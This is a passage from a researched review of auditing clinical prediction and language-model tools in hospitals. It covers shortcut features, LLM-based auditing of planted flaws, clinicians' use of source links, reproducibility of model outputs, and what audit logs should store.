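In one of the four main set-ups, deleting the visible artefacts from the text gave almost the same ranking as the far more elaborate method, but it lowered AUROC slightly in the other three. None of CAST's gains in AUPRC over ordinary training was statistically significant. All the notes came from one hospital, so the results cannot show whether the model would work with another hospital's templates.

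CAST also scores how much each remaining feature raised or lowered a prediction, and Mu and Chen present these scores as an audit trail. Many of the scores look sensible. For example, palliative care raises the predicted risk, and walking without help lowers it. But the strongest risk-raising feature in the paper's longer list responds to a healthy finding, a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds. The shorter table in the main text omits this feature. The model has probably learned something about when doctors write out a full abdominal examination.

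Another feature is labeled in the main table as a flare-up of COPD, a chronic lung disease. The sample passage that activates it reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", followed by drainage, which sounds like a standard list of reasons to call the doctor after an operation. A clinician who saw "COPD exacerbation" listed as a reason for a patient's predicted risk might find no lung disease in the patient's notes.

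Both examples suggest that the method can mistake a habit for clinical evidence when the habit consists of ordinary clinical words. This is because the language model that labels the features judges them by what the words mean, which does let it recognise a line break as an artefact.

### When the note contains the decision

Sometimes a model's prediction only repeats a plan that a doctor has already written down. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,956 patients who had elective spine surgery, of whom 438 went home the next day. Its model predicted next-day discharge from clinical notes. A note from the day of surgery may already contain the words "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". That sentence is excellent evidence, because it is in the record, it supports the prediction and the model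 used it, but a forecast based on it only gives surgeons back their own plan.

The researchers trained a model on the notes and used SHAP to find the words that contributed most to its predictions. They blanked out any of these words that were also on a list of discharge terms, such as "home", "tomorrow" or "dc", in the training notes and retrained the model. They left the test notes unchanged to see whether the new model had stopped relying on those words. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

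| Model | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original notes | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| Trained with cue words blanked out | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| Tree model without notes | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

The second model missed more of the patients who went home early, but its probabilities were more accurate. Cho and colleagues interpret this as less reliance on shortcuts. They did not test the effect of blanking out the same number of random words, so part of the change could come from removing words in general. They also acknowledge that some of the blanked words express legitimate clinical planning. Whether a model should use a phrase like "home tomorrow" depends on what the prediction is for. A bed manager may be happy with a model that picks up surgeons' plans, but a surgeon who wants a second opinion needs one that ignores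 them.

The paper is also unclear about which notes it used. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they removed notes written on or after the day before discharge, which could leave notes from several days. Elsewhere the paper says that all the notes came from the day of surgery. If later notes stayed in, a phrase such as "third day after surgery" would reveal that the patient had not gone home the next day, and filtering out discharge words would not remove it.

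### Why one trace seldom exposes a pattern

In each of these cases, a reviewer who traced one prediction would see a plausible phrase in a real note. The fault is in how the predictions relate to the records across many patients, so a reviewer would have to examine many predictions to find it.

Suppose a predictor gives older women with an irregular heartbeat a 14% risk of death when their true risk is 30%. If one of these patients dies, her death is weak evidence of an error, because a death is only about twice as likely at 30% as at 14%. Every statement in the explanation of her prediction may also be correct. Among 200 such patients, we would expect about 28 deaths, give or take 5, if the predictor were right. About 60 would actually die, which chance cannot reasonably explain.

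An auditor can also find patterns without waiting for outcomes, by comparing the model's predictions for made-up patients who differ in only one respect. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could do this. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies predicted too low a risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The first flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds, which would turn a risk of 30% into about 14%.

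GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models, three times each, without knowing which ones had flaws. It could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of those planted. A program the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but its designers knew what to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the test does not show how well it would find an unexpected one.

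False alarms were the main weakness. The language model reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% failed a test the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the problems that failed were real but small. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the audited model. The language model also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Liu and Yang recommend letting a language model propose problems and having a program test each one before a person reads the list.

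Their models used 25 clinical variables from a trial and no notes, and the flaws were artificial and large. Nobody has yet shown that such an auditor can detect when a predictor relies on documentation habits. The same approach should extend to text, though. An auditor could give the predictor the same patient's note in two hospitals' templates, or with and without the normal abdominal examination, and check whether the predicted risk changes.

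### Causation, calibration and fairness

A finding can affect the prediction without affecting the patient. In CAST, notes about walking independently lower the predicted risk of death. If staff helped a very weak patient take a few steps just so they could write such a note, the predicted risk might fall, but the patient would be no healthier. Similarly, changing the invented patient's pressure reading from 64 to 70 may lower the predicted risk, but a drug that raised the pressure would not necessarily reduce the actual risk by the same amount. Estimating a treatment's effect requires a trial or an analysis designed for that purpose.

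Predicted risks can be poorly calibrated however good the evidence is, because the same traced statements could accompany a risk of 3% or 30%. In CAST's main results, the average calibration gap was 13 to 35 percentage points, depending on the version, although fewer than 4% of the patients died. The average predicted risk must therefore have been several times too high, and a clinician could inspect every concept in the audit trail without discovering this. One likely reason for the error is that training gave each death about 27 times the weight of a survivor, which helps a model detect rare deaths but usually inflates its probabilities.

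Predictions can also be unfair to one group of patients even when every statement in the explanations traces to the record. In the copies where Liu and Yang lowered the risk for one group, software could still have listed each patient's age, blood pressure and symptoms accurately. Patients in that group would have had predictions that were much too low, with explanations as traceable as everyone else's. To find this fault, a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes separately for each group that might be affected.

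Traceable evidence may also be scarcer for some patients. If one group gets fewer blood tests or shorter notes, the system has fewer statements to choose from, and more of them may rest on missing values, like the −1 that TreeText-CTS substitutes for an absent reading. Removing suspicious features does not always solve the problem. Mu and Chen warn that features related to documentation may carry valid clinical information or information linked to patients' backgrounds. They call for experts to review what the software suppresses and for separate tests in each subgroup.

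### Are traceable errors easier to correct?

Supporters of traceable designs can accept all of this and still argue that, since every system makes mistakes, it is better if people can find them. This is a good argument when the mistake is a false statement, because a reader who follows a link to the wrong patient's laboratory result, or to a time window with no reading in it, can report a specific error. It was harder to establish that the coma score had been ignored in the Tree-of-Evidence study, because each unit of evidence covered a whole hour of measurements.

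Direct evidence for this argument is limited. The links that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested sped up checking but did not help people find errors. In the Stanford pilot, the researchers thought the omissions could be identified during review, but the reviewers were the patients' treating doctors.

In a 2025 study at NYU Langone Health in New York, *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, resident doctors edited draft summaries under time pressure. Physicians had written some of the drafts, and a language model had written the others, with its statements linked to the notes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the residents changed a smaller share of the model's drafts than of the physicians', and senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the model's.

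The case for traceability is stronger when it comes to correcting a known error. If a laboratory reports that it mixed up two samples, a hospital with stored links can list every prediction that used the false value. Fixed statements also make it easier to look for patterns across patients, because "minimum MAP is at most 65" has the same wording every time. An auditor can find every patient given that statement, count how many had no pressure reading, and compare deaths with predicted risks among patients with and without a reading. With freely written explanations, the auditor would first have to decide which of several thousand differently worded sentences meant the same thing.

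## Do clinicians check the sources, and does it improve their decisions?

Auditors can use stored links to find errors, but the links protect a patient on the ward only if someone opens the right one in time, notices the error and changes the decision. Suppose clinicians open the link behind one in five false statements, notice the error in four out of five of those, and change their decision half the time when they notice it. They would then correct the decision for 8% of false statements.

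Each of these steps requires separate evidence, because a clinician can trust a link without opening it, open it and miss the error, or find the error after already reaching the right diagnosis.

### Explanations beside a biased prediction

The best-known experiment, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, measured clinicians' decisions. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part. They read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that two of the nine cases came without an AI prediction, to establish how accurate the clinicians were without help.

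The AI predictions came with explanations for 226 of the clinicians and without them for 231. The explanations highlighted areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Some predictions were systematically biased, meaning they were wrong in the same way for a whole type of patient.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Patient Safety Learning's summary of the paper, reports that ordinary predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that a lot of work remains before explanations convey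 a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand.

Anyone can follow a link to the record and see that a time window contains no blood-pressure reading, but inferring from a highlighted patch of lung on an X-ray that a model is biased takes some skill. However, a biased prediction can be based entirely on true readings, and opening the links would then confirm the readings without revealing the bias.

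A smaller experiment also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with a prediction and a highlighted image. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the highlighted image added. The gain from adding the image was not statistically significant, even though it came last, when any effect of practice would have helped.

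Other studies do find that explanations improve accuracy. In one, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the advice was correct in every case. Anything that persuades people to follow correct advice will make them more accurate, even an explanation with no useful content. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice could impair performance. To test whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad, a study has to include both, as Jabbour's did.

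### How often clinicians open a source

No hospital appears to have published how often its clinicians open the sources behind a language model's answers, although several have published detailed figures on most other aspects of the models' use.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant lists the documents it consulted below each answer, and users can click to open them in the record system. Over five months, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it. The paper breaks these conversations down by task, weekday and user, but doesn't report how many documents users opened. Users rated fewer than 1% of the answers, so their ratings can't substitute for that count.

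Duke University's health system has a similar tool called Scout, which attaches a citation to each claim and shows the relevant passage from the note. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports 6,641 queries from 213 users in the last months of 2025. It classifies the queries by task and the users by specialty, but again doesn't report how many citations users opened.

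*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets clinicians at Stanford ask questions about a patient's record. It had 23,000 sessions in its first three months. The monitoring described in the paper covers response times, the types of data people load, common tasks, user feedback and estimated errors, but not whether clinicians open the sources. There may have been little to count at first, because citations to the record were still in development in June 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). By July 2026, ChatEHR had passed 150,000 sessions, according to the Shah Lab, whose charts show usage by role, department, time of day and task.

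This omission is strange, since the software could easily log each click on a source link. Few people leave ratings, so Griot and colleagues recommend recording indirect signs of quality, such as the time before a user's next question. How often users open sources would be an obvious addition.

*Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting how often clinicians check sources. In this test in Norway, 29 physicians each reviewed the records of three real patients with complicated histories and wrote a summary and care plan. Their tool provided ready-made summaries with links to the original notes and logged every click. The physicians opened an average of 2.9 links per review, and reviews lasted about 24 minutes.

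| Average per review | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the record (pages) | 997 | 1,863 | 3,050 |
| Time spent (minutes) | 34 | 20 | 20 |
| Links opened from the summaries | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Notes opened from the list of notes | 10.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The physicians read the record, but they mostly picked notes from the chronological list instead of following links from statements to their sources. Physicians who browse this way may find an omission that no link would lead to, but they are less likely to check a particular statement against its source.

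Link use fell by more than four-fifths between the first patient and the third, although the third record was three times as long. The patients differed and every physician saw them in the same order, so the cause is uncertain. Emén and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been learning the program during the first case or tiring by the later ones. The physicians may instead have checked the first summary, found it reliable and stopped checking. If so, link use on a ward could fall much further over months of daily work.

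A physician on the research team wrote most of these summaries, and readers might be more suspicious of summaries written by a language model. On the other hand, the participants had an uninterrupted session and no patients waiting. The logs also don't record whether participants read the notes they opened. Emén and colleagues cite an earlier test in which physicians had both summaries and notes but answered 70% of clinical questions from the summaries alone.

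### Do clinicians who look find the errors?

Some clinicians clearly check the sources. The Saint-Luc paper includes all 47 ratings from its one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians. One physician reported that the assistant had not accurately transcribed an operation described in a letter, an error that is hard to notice without reading the letter. Another complained that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology results, which turned out to be wrongly indexed. A third marked "palliative care considered" as a hallucination because the notes didn't mention it, although the physician said it was true.

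The physician who reported the badly transcribed operation had given that answer a positive rating. A hospital that investigated only the negative ratings would have missed the error.

These reports can't show what share of errors clinicians catch, because nobody knows how many they overlooked. In the NYU study of discharge summaries, residents missed errors in a language model's drafts even though the drafts linked to the notes. All of the drafts had links, so the study can't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the writing.

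Experts' checking is hard to evaluate, even when they are asked specifically to look for errors. *One note in three* (2026) describes a tool that searches for mistakes in clinical notes drafted by AI scribes from recorded consultations. A physician received 30 possible mistakes, each with the full note and transcript. The tool had confirmed 21 of them and rejected 9, but the physician didn't know which. The physician judged 29 of the 30 to be genuine, including all 9 that the tool had rejected. Another rater was given 16 different items and accepted them all.

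The tool might be good at finding mistakes. It had rejected some possible errors because they were unimportant or followed normal documentation practice, so it was often reasonable for clinicians to agree that something was wrong with the note. But as the paper says, the results would look the same if clinicians accepted whatever a tool flagged. Adding some false flags on correct sentences would have distinguished the two explanations. A hospital could use the same method to test whether clinicians check the evidence behind a risk estimate, by giving them statements with known faults, such as a link to last week's blood pressure, and counting how many faults they find.

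### A randomised trial of answers with sources

The Duke team also ran a randomised trial of Scout with 20 participants: 7 senior physicians, 3 trainees, 3 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and 7 nurses or other clinical staff. Each completed ten cases similar to their own work, such as preparing a patient's history for a meeting about cancer treatment. They used Scout for five cases and the ordinary record system for the other five, in random order. When using Scout, they were told to verify their work, either in Scout or in the record. The three ratings in the table come from a standard workload questionnaire and run from 0 to 100.

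| Measure (lower is better) | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 9.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Overall workload | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Frustration | 31.3 | 28.0 |
| Dissatisfaction with own performance | 20.1 | 24.9 |

All the differences except the one in frustration were statistically significant. The senior physician who had designed each set of cases also scored the finished work from 0 to 10, without knowing which tool a participant had used. Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher and relevance 0.05 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

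Participants worked faster with Scout without any measurable loss of quality, and their work was somewhat more complete. But the trial compared using Scout with not using it, and Scout also searches the record and writes the answer, either of which could explain the improvement. To measure what the citations contributed, a trial would have to give clinicians the same language-model answer with and without its sources, and nobody appears to have published one. The Scout trial also scored written work, so it can't show whether patients would have received better treatment.

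### Do citations raise trust regardless of their quality?

Zhang and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Venkit and colleagues, write that readers often equate citations with credible proof, so the mere presence of a citation can create a false sense of validation. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues found many exact quotations that supported only part of a claim, so readers would often be wrong to stop checking when they see one.

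In the Duke trial, however, citations evidently didn't make participants overconfident. Participants were less satisfied with their own performance when they used Scout, although every answer came with citations and the blinded evaluators saw no decline. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find information themselves become familiar with it, while reviewing an answer means trusting a system whose reasoning is less transparent. They also think participants may have been unsure how to verify answers in a new tool. But participants had just been trained and told to verify answers, which is when people are likely to be most careful.

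Trust is also a poor guide to accuracy. The imaging review describes an experiment in which 118 lay participants saw one of three kinds of explanation for an AI system's output. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change, scored best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. A hospital that used these scores to choose a kind of explanation might pick the most persuasive one, even if another exposed more errors.

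A direct test of clinical citations would show clinicians the same answers with correct links, links to irrelevant passages, or no links, assigned at random. If clinicians trusted answers with irrelevant links as much as those with correct links, and more than those with none, their trust would depend on the presence of links rather than their content.

### How long checking takes

Precise links save time, at least for lay readers. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found this with basketball summaries, and Guan found it with news summaries. A clinician should gain more from a precise link when the alternative is reading a ten-page discharge letter. But the clinician has to judge clinical meaning as well as check that the words match, and a link doesn't speed up that judgment.

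Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe the burden of verification as a remaining barrier to trust in summaries of medical records. Their interface lets a reader click to inspect the source of a single sentence. (Two of the three work for Abstractive Health, a company in this field.)

The Duke researchers split five of Scout's outputs into 187 separate claims, or about 37 per output. At ten seconds a claim, checking one output would take just over six minutes. That is longer than the 3.6 minutes Scout saved, and longer than participants in the trial spent on an entire case with Scout, including the time they spent waiting for it. They can hardly have checked every claim, and a hospital that required clinicians to do so would probably lose the time saving.

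Clinicians don't need to check every claim if they choose well which ones to check. Four of the 187 claims were factually wrong. Someone who opened three links at random, roughly the rate in the Norwegian test, would have about a 6% chance of opening one attached to a wrong claim. An experienced clinician would do better by checking claims that looked surprising or would change the treatment, but would still miss plausible errors.

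### Thirty statements on a ward round

Checking the statements behind a risk estimate also takes time. TreeText-CTS can select 30 statements for a patient. At ten seconds each, a doctor would need five minutes per patient to check them, or an hour and forty minutes for a ward of twenty, not counting any discussion. The statements could therefore go unread even if all of them are traceable.

A hospital could shorten the list in two ways. It could still give the predictor all 30 statements but display only the five highest-ranked. The predicted risk would be just as accurate, but clinicians wouldn't see 25 statements that may have affected it, and one of those might be the false blood-pressure statement. Or the hospital could give the predictor only those five statements. The screen would then show every clinical statement behind the risk, but the predictions would be somewhat less accurate.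 The selector would also have chosen the five from a much longer list, so a fact that changes their meaning could still be missing.

For a ward round, the better compromise is probably to keep all 30 statements in the calculation but show only a few, with a count of the rest and instructions for opening them. The Norwegian tool similarly shows an overview first and details on demand. The software should choose which statements to show partly by how much they need checking. A statement based on a single reading, or on none, should be shown even if the selector ranks it twentieth.

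### Sources that hardly anyone opens

If clinicians open few links, the best reason for a hospital to pay for them is that other people use them. At Duke, a language model compared Scout's claims with the record and marked 17 of the 187 as unsupported. People then checked all the claims by hand and found that 11 of the 17 were supported. In several cases, the checking model had overlooked evidence that Scout had cited correctly. Of the remaining six claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The errors in the other four included out-of-date information that a later note contradicted and symptoms listed in the wrong category.

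Out-of-date information calls for a change to the search, a missing citation for a change to the writing step, and a false alarm for a better checking model. Without links, the reviewers could still have searched the patients' records, but it would have been much harder to tell which note had caused an error. The team keeps the reviewed cases as a reference set and tests Scout against it when a model or prompt changes.

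This kind of review also corrects published error rates. Shah and colleagues estimate 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per ChatEHR summary, using an automated method adapted from VeriFact. Duke used a modified version of the same method, and a hand check of a sample found that about two-thirds of the reported errors were false alarms. The ChatEHR estimates could therefore be too high, though Duke's sample covered only five patients.

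Occasional checking can also expose a fault that appears in many patients' explanations. Suppose a gloss in TreeText-CTS is wrong, and each clinician who sees it has a 10% chance of opening the source and then a 50% chance of noticing and reporting the fault. Each clinician then has only a 5% chance of reporting it, but after 20 have seen it, there is a 64% chance that at least one has reported it, and the hospital can correct the gloss for everybody. A mix-up in one patient's blood samples is less likely to be caught this way, because only a few people will see that patient's evidence.

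Source links that clinicians rarely open could do harm if a hospital treats them as proof that somebody has checked. In its training video, Stanford tells ChatEHR users to verify the output before using it for decisions. That is sensible advice for a single surprising claim but unrealistic for several dozen. American regulators ask whether a clinician can independently review the basis for some kinds of recommendation, but a clinician who can may never do so. After a patient is harmed, an investigator would want to know which statements were on the screen and which links the clinician opened, but could find out only if the software had recorded both.

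## What must be stored so that a prediction can be audited later?

Suppose a patient in intensive care dies of circulatory failure, and six months later a reviewer asks why the prediction system gave a risk of only 4% at 14:00 that day. At that time the system had only one lactate value, a normal result of 1.4 mmol/L from 06:00. The laboratory corrected that result to 2.4 the next day, and it did not release the 13:10 result of 3.9 until 14:20. The record now shows 2.4 at 06:00 and 3.9 at 13:10, so the system appears to have ignored a clear warning.

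The reviewer can discover this only if the hospital kept more than the patient's current record:

| What to keep | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The record as it stood at 14:00, including values corrected later | To tell a bad prediction from a reasonable one based on bad data |
| The data-preparation code, and the versions of the model, prompt and search index | The same readings can give a different risk after an update |
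| The evidence units, with the identifiers of their source observations | To check each statement against the data of the time |
| The risk and any written text, word for word | A second run may not reproduce them |
| What the screen displayed | Clinicians may have seen only part of the output |
| What the clinician did | To separate a poor prediction from a good one that nobody acted on |

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format for most of this, called MedLog. Each time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal material such as retrieved text, the outputs, the outcome and any feedback. The software writes the first part of the record before the model produces any output, so even a failed run leaves a record.

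The display needs its own entry because a log of risks alone would not show which alarms anybody received. In one of their four pilots, in an intensive care unit in Bern, a model called BEACON recalculated each patient's risks every five minutes, but it raised an alarm only above a threshold, and each alarm silenced further ones for a while. The logs showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending them those alarms.

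### Two times for every entry

Each entry needs the time when it was true of the patient and the time when the system learned it. The dead patient's lactate results have these times:

| Lactate (mmol/L) | True of the patient at | System learned it at | Available at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 06:00 | 06:50 | Yes |
| 2.4 (corrects the 1.4) | 06:00 | 09:00 the next day | No |
| 3.9 | 13:10 | 14:20 | No |

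Database researchers call these valid time and transaction time, terms that *Transaction time models in multi-state life insurance* (2022) traces to a 1985 paper by Snodgrass and Ahn. A database that stores both is bitemporal. *ClinicalBench* (2026) describes a clinical example, a network of medical facts that stores both times for every link.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, use the two times to rebuild what a system could have known at a prediction time τ. An entry counts only if

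*t*(event) ≤ τ and *t*(available) ≤ τ

One of their real patients had blood taken for thyroid and vitamin B12 tests 40.10 hours after admission, and the results arrived at 48.07 hours. A prediction made at 44.08 hours must exclude those results, even though the blood had already been drawn. Corrections need a further rule, which is to use the version the system received last when several versions of an entry meet both conditions. Yang and colleagues' software does not track revisions, so it could exclude the 3.9 but could not reliably restore the 1.4.

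Many data sets lack the second time. Yang and colleagues had to assume it for 11% of timed events in MIMIC-IV and for 99.8% in a private collection from Colorado. The first time can be imprecise. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of a nurse who enters an observation at 10:13 and estimates that it was made at 8:20.

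Wrong timestamps can also make a model look much better than it is. Yang and colleagues trained models to predict death around the end of a hospital stay, using the first six hours of data. When they dated every diagnosis from the stay to the moment of admission, as some data conversions do, the model's AUROC was 0.965. The same model scored 0.642 when tested on histories limited to what was known at the time, while a model trained on such histories scored 0.829.

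Late test results mattered far less in that experiment. A model trained ignoring when results arrived came within 0.012 of the best AUROC. A hospital that looks only at average accuracy would therefore see little reason to store arrival times, but without them nobody can judge the 14:00 prediction fairly. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses the term "hindsight reliance" for a model basing a decision on evidence from later in the record. A human reviewer who reads the complete record can easily make the same mistake.

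A hospital can preserve the 14:00 record by copying it or by storing pointers to it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends freezing the information visible at the time of the query. The Bern pilot instead stored pointers to cells in the hospital's research database. Pointers save space and avoid a second copy of sensitive data, but they work only if the database keeps old versions. If the correction overwrites the 1.4, the pointer will lead to the corrected value of 2.4 instead.

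### Why a second run can give different text

After restoring the inputs, a reviewer may want to rerun the system, which is easy if it uses fixed rules. Yang and colleagues converted the same artificial records four times, varying the number of parallel processes, the order of the input files and the reuse of earlier results. Each run produced the same 60 files, byte for byte. Cached text is just as easy to reproduce. TreeText-CTS looks up its clinical glosses in a table, so a reviewer needs the version of the table used for the original prediction to reproduce the wording.

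Text that a language model writes afresh is harder to reproduce. The usual advice is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero, so that it always takes the token with the highest score. The scores themselves can still change, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

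- One after another, each 0.4 disappears in rounding, and the total is 100.
- In pairs, the sums are 100 and 0.8, and the total is 101.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that graphics processors switch between such orders depending on how many requests they handle at once. Other people's requests can therefore alter the scores for this patient. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and every later token depends on the one chosen. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

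Results can differ even when a server runs one request at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found such differences, which came from caching. If a server has already processed the opening of a prompt, it reuses that work and computes fewer tokens at once, which again changes the arithmetic. Clinical systems often begin every prompt with the same instructions, so they are likely to use such a cache.

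This variation also affects numerical risks. Some systems use the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the risk. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly vary between runs, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 vary significantly. A risk of 30% falls in that range, and a small shift could move it across a treatment threshold.

Engineers can force the processor to add in the same order every time, but this slows the server. Zhao and colleagues report that it can cut the tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output slowed all eleven requests on the server and cut total output by 56%. CoRun, a faster method, processes each prompt alone, then pads the group of requests to a constant size while the model generates text. Outputs were identical in the tests, and the server handled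 15% to 324% more work than with the fixed order of addition.

CoRun's guarantee holds only if the model, settings, hardware and software stay the same. A hospital that replaces its servers within the six months loses the guarantee. The safest course is to save the original output word for word and treat a second run as an experiment.

Some systems also call the model several times on purpose. In another MedLog pilot, in San Diego, a language model answered questions for a report on sepsis care, and the software took a majority vote over repeated answers. The answers all agreed for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. But at least one answer differed for 36.6% of patients when the question was whether a note showed that the patient had already been discharged. A log that kept only the winning answer would not show how close the vote was.

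### Models that a vendor changes or withdraws

A hospital that uses a model over the internet may not be able to run the same model again, because the vendor can update it under the same name, change its hidden instructions, or switch it off. The hospital also can't take a fingerprint of the model, because it doesn't have the model's files.

For closed models, Xu proposes that the vendor log the version and settings while the hospital logs everything it sends and receives, and calls this a second-best solution. I would also have the hospital send the model a fixed set of test cases every day. If the answers shift noticeably, the hospital knows roughly when the model changed, even if the vendor didn't announce it.

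If the model were withdrawn, saved inputs and outputs would still show what it wrote at 14:00, but nobody could rerun it to test whether it would have raised the alarm had the 3.9 arrived in time. If a hospital expects to need such tests, it should use a model it can keep or get the vendor to agree in writing to preserve old versions.

### Standards that can carry the trail

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes provenance in terms of entities (such as a lactate result), activities (such as running a model) and agents (the people or software responsible). FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used HL7 standard for exchanging health records, has separate record types for the origin of data (Provenance) and for events in the computer system (AuditEvent).

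| Format | What it records | Example from the 14:00 case |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | What an activity used and produced, and who was responsible | The model run used the lactate of 1.4 and produced the 4% |
| FHIR Provenance | Who or what created a piece of health data, when and from what | Version 3.2 of the model created the stored risk |
| FHIR AuditEvent | Who did what in the system, and when | A nurse opened the risk screen at 14:06 |
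| HL7's AI label | That AI influenced an entry | The stored risk has the label |

The label comes from HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* (2025), a draft guide for trial use. Any entry that AI has influenced must have the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Software can attach the code to a single element, such as the conclusion of a report that a doctor otherwise wrote. The guide defines a fuller Provenance record that covers the model, its input and its output. One of HL7's examples includes both the time of the activity (12:00) and the time the system recorded it (12:05).

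However, HL7 requires only the label for every AI-influenced entry. A hospital could follow the guide and still have no record of which model was used or what data it used, so a reviewer could confirm only that AI was involved.

### What happened, and why

Xu's clinical algorithmic audit trail, proposed in June 2026, sets out what a hospital should record when a language model gives clinical advice. The minimum is:

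- a hash of the model and of the document collection it searches (a hash is a short code computed from data, which changes if the data change)
- the documents that the system retrieved
- the prompt and the exact output, with a time stamp that reveals tampering
- the model's confidence, where the software can obtain or estimate it
- whether the clinician approved, changed or rejected the output, how long the review took, and any reason given for overriding it

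The list omits the code that turned the patient's record into a prompt. The reviewer would need that code if it had dropped the latest lactate result. The list also doesn't separate the model's output from what the screen displayed.

Xu distinguishes traceability, which shows what happened, from explainability, which is meant to show why. Xu wants both but thinks legal accountability should rest mainly on traceability, because explanations of very large models take a lot of computation and few clinicians or lawyers can interpret them.

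This distinction is sound for a single prediction. The trail might show one old lactate value, a risk of 4% and a doctor who looked at the screen for six seconds, without showing that the old lactate value caused the low risk.

Logs from many patients can bring an auditor closer to the cause of a prediction. In Bern, Noori and colleagues examined predictions that BEACON made within eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. They conclude that BEACON partly uses a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried, so its predicted risk falls when nobody orders one. Earlier testing did not show the size of this effect because the developers had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure was missing.

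This pattern is still not proof about one patient. To test the 14:00 prediction directly, the reviewer could change only the age of the lactate result and run the model again. That requires a working copy of the model. The hash in Xu's list only identifies the model and can't be used to run it.

### Storage, privacy and tampering

Numbers and text take up little space. BEACON uses roughly 900 calculated values, so saving them every five minutes, at eight bytes each, would take about 2 megabytes per patient per day, or about 15 gigabytes a year for a full 20-bed unit. Storing scans and continuous waveforms, and keeping old models with the hardware to run them, costs far more. Xu expects the cost of secure logging to be significant, especially for poorer health systems. Xu also suggests keeping the audit trail as long as medical records, which means 7 to 30 years depending on the country and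 the patient's age.

Noori and colleagues suggest saving money by sampling, or by recording details only when a risk is high. The second option is a mistake for this kind of review. In their pilot in Vietnam, the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so a reviewer asking about a risk of 4% would find no record. A hospital should keep at least the inputs and output of every prediction, and save money by storing fewer internal details.

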